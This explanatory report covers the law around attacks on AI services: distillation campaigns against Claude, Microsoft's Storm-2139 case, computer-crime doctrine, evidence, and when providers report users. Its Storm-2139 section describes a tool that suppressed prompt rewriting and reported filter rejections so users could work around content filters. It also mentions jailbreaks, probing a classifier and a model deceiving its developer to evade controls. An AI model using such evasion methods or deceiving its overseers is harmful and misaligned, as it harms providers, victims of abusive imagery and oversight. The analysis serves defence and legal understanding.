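Anthropic's accusation against DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax goes further, because it names companies. The total of more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 accounts divides very unevenly among the three campaigns. Anthropic gives these figures and reasons:

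| Company accused | Exchanges with Claude | Evidence Anthropic describes |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 | Synchronised traffic, identical patterns and shared payment methods; request metadata that led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot | More than 3.4 million | Request metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | More than 13 million | Request metadata and infrastructure; timing that matched the company's public product plans |

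Anthropic says it attributed each campaign to a specific company with "high confidence". It used request metadata, which is information that accompanies a query, such as the name of the program that sent it. It also used network addresses and, in some cases, reports from industry partners who had seen the same actors on their own platforms.

The shared payments and timing show coordination, but they don't by themselves identify DeepSeek. A reseller could produce the same patterns, and Anthropic says one of the resellers involved mixed copying traffic with requests from unrelated customers. Linking the accounts to the companies therefore depends mainly on the metadata, which Anthropic doesn't publish. The metadata would be strong evidence if it contained, say, a DeepSeek researcher's work address, but weak evidence if it contained only a common first name.

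Identifying the right researcher does not prove that they were copying the model rather than just using it. Suppose a programmer working with Claude makes 300 exchanges a day. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would then be 500 days of work, which 20 employees could do in five weeks. That volume is compatible with ordinary use, although Anthropic does not offer Claude in China and such use would still break its terms. The content of the prompts is stronger evidence of copying. Anthropic describes prompts that asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer, and others that made it grade answers against fixed criteria, both of which produce training data. For MiniMax, the same calculation gives about 43,000 days of work. Individual employees are unlikely to account for that volume, but a product that passed its customers' requests to Claude could.

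Anthropic also says that MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release. This fits a copying campaign, but many honest developers also switch to a new model on the first day. The match with MiniMax's product plans is better evidence, because Anthropic says it detected the campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. If the match had been found only after that release, it could have been a coincidence that turned up because someone was looking for a match.

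Fortune (2026) reported the claims as Anthropic's allegations, and TechInformed noted that none of the three companies had responded publicly at the time of publication. Outsiders can check the dates against MiniMax's announcements, but they can't check the metadata against the staff profiles. Anthropic also has an interest in the conclusion, because the companies are its competitors and it uses the campaigns to argue for its long-held position that exports of advanced chips should be restricted. That is no reason to think the accusation is false, and the partners' report may corroborate it, but no one has published an independent check.

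Statements of confidence are also hard to compare. American intelligence agencies use "likely" for a probability of 55% to 80% and "very likely" for 80% to 95%, while "high confidence" describes the quality of the evidence behind a judgement. A company may use the same words without following those definitions. Giving a separate level of confidence for each of the three conclusions would help readers, because a company can have high confidence that accounts are linked while knowing little about who pays for them.

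### Microsoft's case against Storm-2139

A provider that sues can put its accusation before a judge and gains legal powers it otherwise lacks. Microsoft did this and used such powers in its case against a group it calls Storm-2139, which abused the Azure OpenAI Service, Microsoft's hosted version of OpenAI's models.

Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025) alleges that in late July 2024 the company noticed someone using customers' access keys to generate prohibited images. Microsoft concluded that the keys were stolen. A provider that checked only which accounts were used would have blamed the customers, who included companies in Pennsylvania and New Jersey. Microsoft doesn't know exactly how the attackers obtained all of the keys, but people often publish keys by accident in their program code, and thieves use software to search for them.

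According to Microsoft, the group offered its users a program called de3u, which had a simple interface for requesting pictures from the image generator DALL-E. The program sent each request to the group's reverse proxy, a server that added a stolen key, forwarded the request to Microsoft and returned the picture. Users therefore needed neither an account nor programming skills. Microsoft says users made thousands of harmful images, including sexual images of celebrities who had not consented.

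The tools also helped users get past Microsoft's safeguard classifiers. De3u tried to stop the service from rewriting a prompt into a safer one, and it reported whether the content filter had rejected the prompt. Microsoft alleges that these features let the group work out how to evade the filter, which is a query attack carried out with text prompts. The proxy also recorded prompts and filter results, so the group's server held a second log of its activity. Microsoft's log mainly linked requests to the victims' keys. The group's log might show who sent the requests, which could make it valuable evidence if investigators obtained it.

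#### From aliases to names

Microsoft sued ten unnamed people ("John Does") in a federal court in Virginia in December 2024. A company can do this when it knows what the defendants did but not their names, and then ask the judge for permission to demand records from hosting companies, internet providers and others. This compulsory collection of evidence is called discovery, and Microsoft credits "investigation and discovery" for the names in its later complaint.

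Names can also come from tips. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) reports that after the lawsuit became public, people on channels Microsoft was monitoring speculated about who the John Does were. One anonymous post claimed that the developer known as "Fiz" had revealed a real name on two programming sites, and another linked to a matching LinkedIn profile. Suspected members also emailed Microsoft's lawyers to blame one another. Someone who wants to shift suspicion or settle a quarrel could easily name an innocent person. Such tips are useful for deciding which records to request, but the records have to support them. The complaint ties Fiz to control of the de3u website, the code repositories and stolen keys, which is closer to what a court would need.

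In February 2025, Microsoft named four defendants, who appeared to live in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It had also identified two people in the United States but withheld their names to avoid interfering with possible criminal investigations. The complaint divides the defendants into those who supplied the tools and those who used them. Three of the users had apparently made no prohibited images, but Microsoft sued them anyway because its main computer-crime claim depends on entering the service with a stolen key, regardless of what the intruder asked for afterwards.

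#### The claims and the orders

The complaint contains seven claims, each covering a different part of the scheme:

- unauthorised access under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main American computer-crime law, which also allows victims to sue;
- bypassing the technical protection of Microsoft's copyrighted software;
- supplying tools for that purpose;
- false designation of origin, because the images carried hidden data with Microsoft's trademark;
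- racketeering, meaning a pattern of crimes by an organised group;
- trespass on Microsoft's computers;
- interference with Microsoft's contracts with the customers who lost their keys.

To sue under the CFAA, Microsoft had to show a loss of at least $5,000 in one year, and it says its investigation alone cost well over that. The copyright claim could be worth between $500,000 and $6.25 million, since Microsoft alleges at least 2,500 acts of circumvention at $200 to $2,500 each. Microsoft did not claim breach of contract, presumably because the defendants used other people's accounts. It did include that claim in a later suit against people who allegedly opened more than 580 fraudulent customer accounts themselves, according to internetcases' *Computer Crime*.

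To establish jurisdiction over people in Iran or Vietnam, Microsoft argued that they had aimed their conduct at Virginia by choosing web addresses ending in .org and .net, since the registries that manage those endings are based in Reston, Virginia. The registries' location also helps in practice, because an American court can order them to hand over an address even if its owner never appears in court.

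Akin Gump's *Microsoft Files Amended Complaint in Case Against Malicious Use* explains that Microsoft filed the case under seal so the defendants had no warning, and the court unsealed it in January 2025. By then the judge had authorised the seizure of a website central to the scheme, according to Law360's *Microsoft Corporation v. Does 4-10 Operating an Azure Abuse Network* (2024). The court issued a temporary restraining order, which can take effect before the other side has been heard, and a preliminary injunction, which lasts while the case continues.

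#### The outcome

Microsoft's *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008*, which lists the company's operations with entries up to June 2026, reports the seizure of the group's web addresses but no judgment, damages or arrests. It does report such results for other cases, including arrests in Nigeria and prison sentences of two to three years in Egypt. The seizure is therefore probably the main public result so far, although a criminal investigation could continue in secret.

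A final judgment might add little to what is known about the evidence. If defendants don't appear, an American court can generally accept the facts alleged in the complaint and enter a default judgment. In an earlier Microsoft case against two John Does, the US District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia granted a default judgment and a permanent injunction after nobody had objected (*Order*, 2021). Such a judgment gives a company control of web addresses, but no defendant has cross-examined its investigators or offered another explanation.

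Microsoft calls the lawsuit a powerful deterrent and cites the panic in the group's channels. That panic doesn't show that members stopped, and some responded by publishing the lawyers' personal information. Microsoft also says the group would have kept using the stolen keys past September 2024 if the company had not cancelled and replaced them. This cheaper technical measure ended that access three months before the lawsuit, and the seizure made it harder to distribute the tools again.

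Better evidence that legal action has an effect comes from Microsoft's case against Storm-1152, a group in Vietnam that sold about 750 million fraudulent Microsoft accounts. Microsoft reports that legal action and improved detection together reduced fraudulent sign-ups by about 60%, but doesn't say how much of that came from the legal action. The law firm Cahill (2024) reports that Microsoft needed a second injunction because the defendants had violated the first.

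### When a ban makes later access unlawful

The Storm-2139 defendants allegedly used stolen keys, so the lack of permission was plain, but most people who attack a classifier use their own accounts. The CFAA makes it an offence to obtain information from a computer by intentionally accessing it "without authorization" or by exceeding one's authorized access. Three court cases help show when a banned user breaks this law.

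Power Ventures ran a website that let people see several social networks in one place. With its users' permission, it logged in to their Facebook accounts and sent invitations through them. In December 2008, Facebook sent the company a letter telling it to stop, and blocked its network addresses. Power Ventures changed addresses and carried on. In 2016, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that breaking a website's terms is not enough for liability under the CFAA, but that Power Ventures had no authorisation after the letter because its users' consent could not override Facebook's explicit refusal. The court also indicated that getting around a blocked address would not have been enough for liability without further notice, since a person may not know why a connection has failed.

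The Supreme Court narrowed the law in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Van Buren, a police sergeant, had looked up a number plate in a police database for money. He was allowed to use the database, but not for that purpose. The Court held that he had not exceeded his authorised access, because that depends on whether someone may enter a particular part of a computer, not on why they do so. It compared access to a gate that is either up or down, and left open whether a contract can close the gate or only a technical barrier can.

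In *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn* (2022), hiQ had collected public LinkedIn profiles after LinkedIn told it to stop. The Ninth Circuit concluded that the CFAA probably doesn't apply to pages that anyone can read without permission. The ruling was preliminary, and it didn't protect hiQ from other claims. The trial court later found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, and hiQ accepted a judgment of $500,000.

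These cases suggest that whether an attack counts as unauthorised access depends on the classifier. Someone who attacks a chatbot's safeguard classifier from a valid account breaks the contract but probably doesn't access the computer without authorisation. If the provider clearly bans that person and they return through another account, the case resembles Power Ventures. A free image classifier that needs no account is closer to the public pages in hiQ, so a cease-and-desist letter may make little difference. This comparison is less certain because each query runs the provider's model, whereas hiQ only read existing pages. The Ninth Circuit's decisions don't bind courts elsewhere, including the one in Virginia that heard Microsoft's case.

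The wording of the ban therefore matters. A user told only that "this account has been closed" could argue that they were free to open another. A notice that "you may no longer use this service through any account", sent to an address the person reads, rules out that argument. The provider should keep a copy and a record of delivery. Milder responses, such as slowing a user down or secretly giving false answers, don't have this effect because the provider is still letting the user in.

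Even a perfect notice is evidence only against the person who received it. To use it in court, the provider has to prove that the same person controls the new account, which again requires linking accounts. An attacker who lost 97 accounts under false names may have received 97 notices, but the provider still has to connect at least one of them, and the later queries, to the defendant.

If a ban revokes permission, a user whom software banned by mistake could risk a lawsuit by opening a second account. Researchers run the same risk. Since 2022, the US Department of Justice has told federal prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research under the CFAA, but this policy doesn't stop a company from suing. A provider that uses bans to revoke permission should at least offer a working appeal.

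### Whether a misleading input is itself an offence

An authorised user of a classifier might send it a picture designed to produce the wrong label. Because the user has not stolen a key or entered a forbidden part of the system, *Van Buren* makes a charge of unauthorised access hard to sustain. However, another part of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) covers sending information that intentionally causes "damage" without authorisation. The Act defines damage as any impairment to the integrity or availability of data, a program, a system or information.

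A prosecutor could argue that a classifier that calls a pistol a power drill has lost its integrity. The defense could reply that the attacker has changed nothing, since the model has the same weights as before, gives every other user the same answers, and has computed exactly what its designers built it to compute. On that view, the attacker has only found an existing mistake, so an ordinary adversarial example does no damage. This reply is weaker for poisoning, which leaves the model permanently worse. An attack that sends so many queries that other customers lose service also fits the definition of damage much better, because it impairs availability.

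A user who jailbreaks a safeguard classifier gets an answer that the provider meant to withhold. It is hard to say which part of the computer was off limits, because the user was allowed to question the model and the answer did not exist until the model wrote it. One could still argue that the classifier is a closed gate and the jailbreak a way around it. In the Storm-2139 case, Microsoft made this argument under copyright law instead, claiming that evading the content filter gave access to parts of its software that would otherwise have stayed closed. A default judgment on that claim would give other courts little guidance.

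English law may be stricter. The Computer Misuse Act covers unauthorised acts intended to impair the operation of a program. In a 2006 case about a teenager who had sent about five million emails to his former employer, the High Court held that the owner of a mailbox consents to ordinary messages but not to messages sent to disrupt the system. By analogy, a provider consents to label customers' photographs, but perhaps not pictures made to defeat the classifier. Unlike the flood of emails, though, a single misleading picture does not stop the system from working properly.

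In either country, it is usually easier to prosecute what an attacker does after tricking the classifier than the submission of the input that tricked it. Selling a prohibited weapon or defrauding the recipient of a spam message is a crime whether or not tricking the filter is also a crime.

### Turning logs into evidence

A court may reject a technically convincing log if the provider cannot show where it came from. Under American federal rules, whoever presents a record must offer enough evidence that it is what they claim. For electronic records, a qualified person can often do this in a written certificate. For a copy, the evidence is usually the hash that the investigator computed when saving the log.

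The hash can only show that the log has not changed since the investigator computed it, so the provider also needs a record of how people handled the log. This record should state who exported the log, from which system and when, who has had access since, and what each person did with the copy. Analysts should work on a duplicate, because if an investigator corrects a clock error or deletes irrelevant users' records in the only copy, the defence can easily argue that the evidence was altered, even if every change was sensible.

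Delay can destroy the evidence. According to Microsoft's complaint, the Azure OpenAI Service keeps prompts and answers for up to 30 days. Microsoft discovered the abuse in late July 2024 and sued in December. Without a special order to preserve them, the July prompts would have expired before the end of August.

An engineer can explain to the court how the system logs queries, but an opinion that the queries form an attack normally has to come from an expert. The expert must show that the method behind the opinion is reliable, and a judge may ask whether anyone has tested it, how often it is wrong and whether other specialists accept it. A false positive rate measured on laboratory images is weak evidence of how often the method would wrongly flag queries from a defendant who operates a security camera.

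The expert also has to state the error rate correctly. In the earlier example of a million accounts, only 0.36% of innocent accounts reached five flags, but 97% of the accounts with five flags belonged to innocent users. A lawyer might confuse the two figures and tell the court that there is only a 0.36% chance that the defendant is innocent. Five flags alone would not meet the standard for a civil claim, which is generally a probability above 50%, or for a criminal conviction, which is proof beyond reasonable doubt.

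The defence may ask to examine the detector, including its threshold and secret encoder. A judge can restrict that material to lawyers and experts, but it might still leak, and a provider that refuses to disclose it may lose the right to rely on the flags. Often the provider doesn't need the flags as evidence, because the investigator used them only to decide where to look, much like an anonymous tip. If the log contains 5,510 pictures that lead step by step from a drill to a pistol, an expert can show the court that sequence and explain it without mentioning the threshold. The court also needs proof of who sent the queries, and payment records, login times and the defendant's own messages are usually better evidence of that than anything the classifier recorded.

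## When a provider may or must inform authorities

A provider that has reconstructed an attack and linked it to an account may want to tell the police, and sometimes has to. Informing the authorities can mean four different acts, each with its own rules:

- a referral, in which the provider reports a user to the police on its own initiative;
- a mandatory report, which a law requires once the provider knows certain facts;
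- an answer to a legal demand, such as a search warrant;
- the sharing of technical indicators, such as the hash of a malicious file or the address of an attacker's server, with a security agency or other companies.

A warrant may require a provider to hand over a conversation that the provider was not allowed to disclose voluntarily.

### What an American provider may volunteer

American law imposes no general duty to report a crime. OpenAI relies on this in its defense against a Florida lawsuit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University. The company argues that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

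The Stored Communications Act of 1986 forbids many voluntary reports. Under the text reproduced in OpenJurist's *18 USC 2702*, a company offering a communication service to the public "shall not knowingly divulge" the contents of stored communications. Contents are anything that reveals a communication's substance or meaning, such as a prompt or an uploaded picture. A safeguard classifier's score for "biological weapons" probably counts too, because it reveals what the user wrote about. Looser rules apply to account records, such as names, payment details and query times.

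| What the provider holds | Giving it to American authorities unasked | Giving it to another company |
|---|---|---|
| Contents | Only under an exception | Only under an exception |
| Account records | Only under an exception | Allowed by this Act |

A provider can therefore give a suspect's name to a competitor more easily than to the FBI, although other privacy laws and its own promises may prevent both disclosures.

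Under the emergency exception, a provider may disclose material to a government agency if it believes in good faith that a danger of death or serious physical injury requires disclosure without delay. Congress loosened this test in 2002. Before then, the provider had to "reasonably" believe that the danger was "immediate", according to the amendment notes in the official text (GPO, 2010). An honest mistake is now easier to defend, but the provider may disclose only communications that relate to the emergency, not the user's whole history. As a partial check on mistakes, an official summary must explain the basis for emergency disclosures of contents made to the Department of Justice if it closes the investigation without charges, according to FindLaw's *18 U.S.C. § 2702*. The summary doesn't cover disclosures to local police.

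A second exception covers disclosures that are necessary to protect the provider's own rights or property, such as a complaint about stolen access keys or about a flood of queries that stops the service from working. A report about a user who describes a plan to poison a neighbour has to meet the emergency test instead, because it protects the neighbour rather than the provider.

The Act also lets a provider disclose contents to police if it obtained them inadvertently and they appear to concern a crime. An engineer who comes across a fraud while repairing a database could rely on this. A provider that runs a detector to find attacks probably couldn't, since it obtained the evidence on purpose.

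Consent is another exception, and a provider might argue that users consented by accepting its privacy policy. OpenAI's policy, as copied in ConductAtlas' *Government Authority Data Disclosure*, mentions sharing personal data with "government authorities, industry peers, or other third parties in compliance with the law". The argument is weak because "in compliance with the law" limits the clause to sharing the law already permits.

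### Whether the Act covers AI services

Congress wrote the Act for email and rented computers. Lawfare explains that it covers two kinds of provider: electronic communication services, which let users send and receive messages, and remote computing services, which store or process data for the public.

Chatbots probably qualify. In *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models*, Pfefferkorn (2026) points out that courts have treated exchanges between a person and a website as electronic communications for over 20 years, even though no human is at the other end. On that reasoning, both prompts and answers are contents. The panellists in Perkins Coie's *Old Doctrines, New Terrain* agreed that many chatbots are probably both kinds of provider. Pfefferkorn adds that a federal agent cited the Act when applying for a warrant to OpenAI, but concedes that the agent may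 have copied the wording from an earlier application.

An image classifier processes pictures for its users, so it resembles a remote computing service. However, the Act protects contents held by such a service only if the provider's access is limited to storage and processing. In 2024, in a case where a murder defendant sought messages from Meta and Snap, a California appeal court concluded that the companies fall outside the Act because they can use customers' data for their own business. By the same logic, a provider that trains its classifier on customers' pictures might be free to disclose them. EFF, a digital rights group, has urged the California Supreme Court to overrule the decision.

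A cautious provider will assume that the Act applies, because users can sue over an unlawful disclosure. But it may then withhold information that it was allowed to disclose.

### The American duty to report child sexual abuse material

The main exception to a provider's freedom to stay silent is child sexual abuse. Under section 2258A of the federal criminal code, a communication or remote computing service must report apparent child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) as soon as reasonably possible after gaining actual knowledge of it. NCMEC passes the reports to the police. Since 2024, the duty has also covered child sex trafficking and online enticement of children.

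The provider decides whether its report includes the picture, the user's identity, network addresses and the surrounding conversation. The Stored Communications Act allows it to send the contents of communications with the report. The provider must then preserve what it reported for a year. A large provider that knowingly and wilfully fails to report can be fined up to $850,000 for the first failure.

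The law does not require the provider to search for such material. A classifier's flag may not amount to actual knowledge, especially if the classifier detects only nudity. But a provider that deliberately ignored a reliable match with a known picture would be taking a serious risk.

This duty produces far more disclosures than government requests for user data do. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 such reports for the first half of 2026, compared with 794 government requests, or about 160 reports for every request. One user can cause many reports, so the total is not a count of offenders.

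### When a provider's search counts as a government search

The Fourth Amendment protects people from unreasonable searches by the government. Police can generally use what a company finds when it examines its own logs for its own reasons, because the company is not the government. But if the FBI informally asks a provider to watch one customer's queries, a court may treat the provider as the government's agent and exclude the evidence. Courts usually consider whether officials knew of and accepted the search, and whether the company was pursuing its own purposes or helping the police.

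The duty to report abuse material has generally not made providers government agents, because it requires them to report the material but not to search for it. In *United States v. Ackerman* (2016), however, a federal appeals court treated NCMEC as part of the government, or at least as its agent.

Even when a company finds evidence lawfully, police may need a warrant to examine it further. The Supreme Court held in *United States v. Jacobsen* (1984) that officers may repeat a private search without a warrant but may not extend it. In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), Google's software had flagged four email attachments because their hashes matched those of known child abuse images. An officer opened the attachments without a warrant, although no Google employee had opened them. The Ninth Circuit held that the officer had extended Google's search, although two other appeals courts had accepted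 similar evidence.

A classifier's flag would be harder to defend than the match in *Wilson*. A matching hash shows that a file is almost certainly identical to one somebody has seen before, whereas a flag shows only that an item resembles others or probably belongs to a category. Before the provider makes a report, an employee should therefore look at each item it intends to send and record having done so. The police can then examine the same items without learning anything the company didn't already know.

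### Answering a legal demand

When an agency asks for data, the provider has to check whether the demand is valid and how much it covers. Under its *Government User Data Request Policy*, which took effect on 1 January, OpenAI (2026) discloses account data to American authorities in response to a subpoena, court order or warrant, but discloses user content only in response to a warrant or its equivalent. A subpoena is a demand for evidence that often needs no judge's approval, while a warrant requires a judge to find probable cause.

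OpenAI's rule for contents is stricter than the oldest part of the statute. *18 U.S.C. § 2703 Required Disclosure of Customer Communications Or Records* (vLex, 2023) requires a warrant for contents that a communication service has stored for 180 days or less. In 2010, a federal appeals court held in *United States v. Warshak* that the Fourth Amendment protects stored email, and large technology companies then began to insist on warrants for older contents too.

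Under the policy, a request must specify the records, the period and the accounts. An officer who knows that an account attacked a classifier in March could ask for its prompts from that month, but not for "everything suspicious". If the officer is still preparing the warrant, OpenAI will preserve the data for 90 days and can extend this by another 90. Otherwise, a log that is normally kept for 30 days could expire before the warrant is ready.

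OpenAI notifies the user before disclosing anything unless the law forbids notice. It may also withhold notice in exceptional circumstances, for example if a thief controls the account and would read the notice. Investigators who need secrecy for other reasons must obtain an order prohibiting notification.

In an emergency, OpenAI may disclose data without a warrant. The requesting officer must explain the danger, why there is no time for the usual procedure, and how the data would help. OpenAI staff then have to judge that explanation, often without being able to check it. A criminal could pose as a police officer to obtain a victim's data, though OpenAI requires every request to come through a single online portal.

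OpenAI's *Government requests for user data* reports that the company received 146 requests for contents and 28 emergency requests in the first half of 2026, up from 75 and 10 in the previous six months. These totals exclude requests under the main national-security powers. Anthropic uses nearly the same categories. Private litigants must follow a separate procedure, and Colorado Lawyer's *From Prompt to Production* argues that the Stored Communications Act probably bars AI providers from giving them the contents of chats.

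Police may also have a prompt and want to know who sent it. Pfefferkorn notes that the warrant to OpenAI concerned one account, which the company could apparently find from a particular prompt and its answer. The same search could return every account that sent that prompt. If the prompt were a jailbreak copied from a forum, the list could include thousands of curious people and researchers. OpenAI has a reason to refuse such a search, because its policy requires a request to identify the accounts unambiguously.

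The government's usual argument for easier access is the third-party doctrine. CRS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* explains that customers often share information with technology companies in the ordinary course of using a product, and can lose constitutional protection by doing so. *ChatGPT, Claude, and the Fourth Amendment* (Suarez and Mieczkowski, 2026) argues that the Supreme Court's June 2026 decision in *Chatrie v. United States* undercuts this argument for chat logs, although the decision never mentions AI. The panel reported by Perkins Coie cautioned that a court might still find less protection where a chatbot passes data through several outside tools.

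### Sharing technical indicators

A provider can often warn others about an attack without identifying a customer. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 authorises companies to share cyber threat indicators with each other and with the federal government, even where other laws would otherwise forbid it. Indicators include malicious code, attackers' server addresses and methods of defeating a security control. Before sharing, the company must remove personal information that it knows is not directly related to the threat.

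Hunton's *Congress Extends Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Through September 2026* lists protections for companies that follow the rules, including protection from some lawsuits and limits on how regulators may use the information. A company that shares indicators with the government generally has to use the Department of Homeland Security's official channel to receive full liability protection. The government may also use indicators to investigate certain crimes, so sharing them can contribute to a prosecution.

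It is unclear how far this law covers attacks on classifiers. Its definition of a threat requires an unauthorised effort to harm the security of a system or its information, and excludes conduct that only breaches a consumer service's terms. Malware tested against a filter easily fits the definition. Someone who gets a chatbot to write a forbidden answer may only have broken the terms. The successful prompt could still be a method of defeating a security control, but the provider can be less confident of the law's protection in that case.

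The law's original term ended on 30 September 2025. Congress has let it lapse twice, each time reviving it for a short period. The latest extension, described in Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026), ends on 11 December 2026, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. The House has passed a defence bill that would extend the law to 2035, but the Senate had not begun to debate its own version by early November. According to The Ritz Herald's *Congress Clears Major Energy Permitting Overhaul as Shutdown Talks Continue*, negotiators were discussing another temporary funding bill in early December, which would run until late March. That bill would keep the sharing law in force only if it included an extension.

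If the law lapses, companies can still share information, as Mondaq's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Lapses* explains, but new exchanges lose the law's protection. The law would no longer override the Stored Communications Act for those exchanges. A provider could still describe an attack method in general terms, but it would have to be more careful about sharing a customer's uploaded file. Industry associations also warn that a lapse would endanger Gold Eagle, a Treasury Department clearinghouse through which companies and agencies find and repair software vulnerabilities.

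### What EU law requires and limits

Article 18 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires some reports that American law only permits. A hosting service that becomes aware of information raising a suspicion of a crime that threatens someone's life or safety must promptly inform the police or judicial authorities. The duty covers past, present and likely future crimes. The provider must send all relevant information it has to the member state concerned, which may be where the suspected crime, the suspect or the victim is located. If it can't identify that state with reasonable certainty, it can inform Europol or the authorities of the state where it is established or has its legal representative.

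A suspicion is enough to trigger the duty, and small companies are not exempt. But the duty applies only to hosting services, so a file-storage service has it, while a provider that only labels pictures probably doesn't. It is unclear whether email services have it, because they store messages, but the Act's preamble treats email as interpersonal communication and lists such services among those that merely transmit information. For chatbots, the uncertainty about stored conversations matters more here than it does for bans, because the provider must decide quickly whether it has a legal duty. The Commission's classification of ChatGPT as a search engine doesn't resolve this uncertainty. The Act imposes no general duty to monitor users, so a provider can't use Article 18 to justify reading every conversation.

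When a provider has no duty to report, it needs another legal basis for giving personal data to the police. The GDPR's preamble treats reporting a possible crime in an individual case as a legitimate interest. In *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), however, the EU's Court of Justice held that a private company cannot in principle rely on a legitimate interest in sharing information with the police when this is unrelated to its business. The two positions are compatible if the provider found the evidence while protecting its own service and reports only that case. It would be much harder to justify a programme of collecting data on all users in case the police might want it.

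Article 10 of the GDPR adds that a private company may process data about criminal convictions and offences only under official control or where EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards. Whether an unproven suspicion counts as such data depends partly on how concrete it is, and national practice varies. A record that an account sent 14,720 similar pictures is probably harmless in this respect, but a file naming someone as a "cybercriminal", shared among ten companies, comes close to the private criminal register that Article 10 is meant to prevent. Companies that share indicators in Europe should therefore leave out names and accusations wherever a hash or an attack pattern would be enough.

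### Whether a failed attack is an incident

Separate laws require AI companies to report serious incidents. These reports concern what a system did or allowed, so they usually don't need to identify a user.

| Law | Who reports, and to whom | Deadline | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | The system's provider, to the national market surveillance authority | 15 days at most; 10 for a death; 2 for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure | In practice 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, when the high-risk rules begin |
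| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | The model's provider, to the EU's AI Office and sometimes national authorities | Without undue delay | 2 August 2025; the Commission could impose fines from 2 August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models, to the Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 1 January 2026 |
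| New York's RAISE Act | Large frontier developers, to an office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | 1 January 2027 |

Most providers of ordinary classifiers fall outside all four. California's law, for instance, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, far more than a spam filter needs.

A detected attack that failed is normally not an incident under these laws. The AI Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious damage to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. If an attacker sends a face-recognition system 5,000 altered photographs and the system rejects them all, none of these harms has occurred. But if the last photograph succeeds and the police arrest the wrong person, the provider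 may have to report the incident.

California's list of critical safety incidents includes theft of a model's weights that results in death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, and loss of control of a model that causes death or injury. A blocked request for weapons instructions matches none of these, and neither does a successful jailbreak that harms nobody. One item on the list requires no injury, but it concerns the model's conduct rather than a user's. A developer must report a model that deceives the developer to get around its controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

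New York's legislature first passed a broader definition that included some unauthorised uses of a model if they gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The amended law follows California's approach more closely.

Failed attacks can reasonably be left out of reporting requirements. In tests by Cunningham and colleagues, invited testers alone made about 198,000 attempts against one safeguard system, and a regulator would learn little from a report on each. But a near success can reveal a weakness that other companies share. The EU's NIS2 Directive, which covers many cloud providers, lets companies report near misses voluntarily. A similar channel for classifiers could accept monthly summaries of new attack methods, without any user data.

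### The rules applied to five cases

#### Someone probes an image classifier

In the hypothetical attack on a marketplace's classifier, the attacker sent 5,510 pictures to learn how to get a pistol classified as a power drill. Neither American nor EU law requires the provider to report this. A provider in the United States could report it to the police as a crime against its own service, but should include only what it needs to protect itself, such as the account records and a sample of the pictures.

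For the six handgun listings, the provider can instead tell the marketplace which uploads were affected, because the marketplace sent those pictures through its own account. The marketplace can then report the sellers from its own records. In Europe, the classifier is probably not a hosting service, and the GDPR would allow a limited report about this one case. The incident laws don't apply.

#### A criminal tests malware against a filter

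If a user uploads 300 versions of a file until a malware filter classifies one as harmless, no American law requires the provider to report it. The uploaded file counts as contents, so the provider needs a legal exception to disclose it in an ordinary referral. While the 2015 law is in force, however, the provider can share the file's hash, the malicious code and the address of the server it contacts with the Department of Homeland Security or other security companies. It should normally remove the user's name, which also avoids accusing a malware researcher who was testing the filter legitimately.

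If the file contains a note demanding ransom from a named hospital, the provider may believe in good faith that patients are in danger. It could then give American authorities the file and the account details. In the EU, a hosting service with the same evidence would have to report its suspicion, because an attack on a hospital threatens lives.

#### Repeated attempts to get weapons instructions

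A user who says they are writing a novel asks a chatbot 40 times how to make a nerve agent, and the safeguard classifier blocks every request. In the United States, the provider may report the user to authorities only if it believes in good faith that there is an emergency, and the blocked requests alone do little to support that belief. If the user also names a school and a date, the provider may send any American government agency the messages about the plan and the data needed to find the user, but not unrelated conversations.

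If the chatbot counts as a hosting service in the EU, its provider must report the version with the school and the date. Whether it must also report the version without them depends on whether the questions alone raise a suspicion that a crime is likely, and providers may reasonably disagree about that. Whether the law permits a voluntary referral is a separate question from how strong the evidence for one should be.

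The blocked attempts are not incidents under the California or New York law. The provider can warn other AI companies about the method of disguise, preferably in its own words. The user's exact prompt counts as the contents of a communication, and the 2015 law's protection is doubtful here.

#### An upload of abuse material

An American provider that sees a picture that appears to show child sexual abuse must report it to NCMEC, whether the user was attacking the classifier or just wanted a label. The report may contain the picture, the account data and the related messages. Employees shouldn't email copies to colleagues, other companies or a local police officer, because distributing them is a serious crime. For the same reason, the provider has to keep the preserved copy under strict control and out of its training data.

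A provider that stores only hashes or encodings may never gain actual knowledge, and so have nothing to report. A company that considers itself outside the Stored Communications Act might also argue that the reporting duty does not apply to it, because the duty uses the same two categories of provider, but it would be unwise to test that argument.

In the EU, a hosting service must inform the authorities of suspected child sexual abuse, which the preamble to the Digital Services Act gives as an example of the crimes covered. A service that only classifies pictures may have a duty under national law instead.

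#### An attack from abroad

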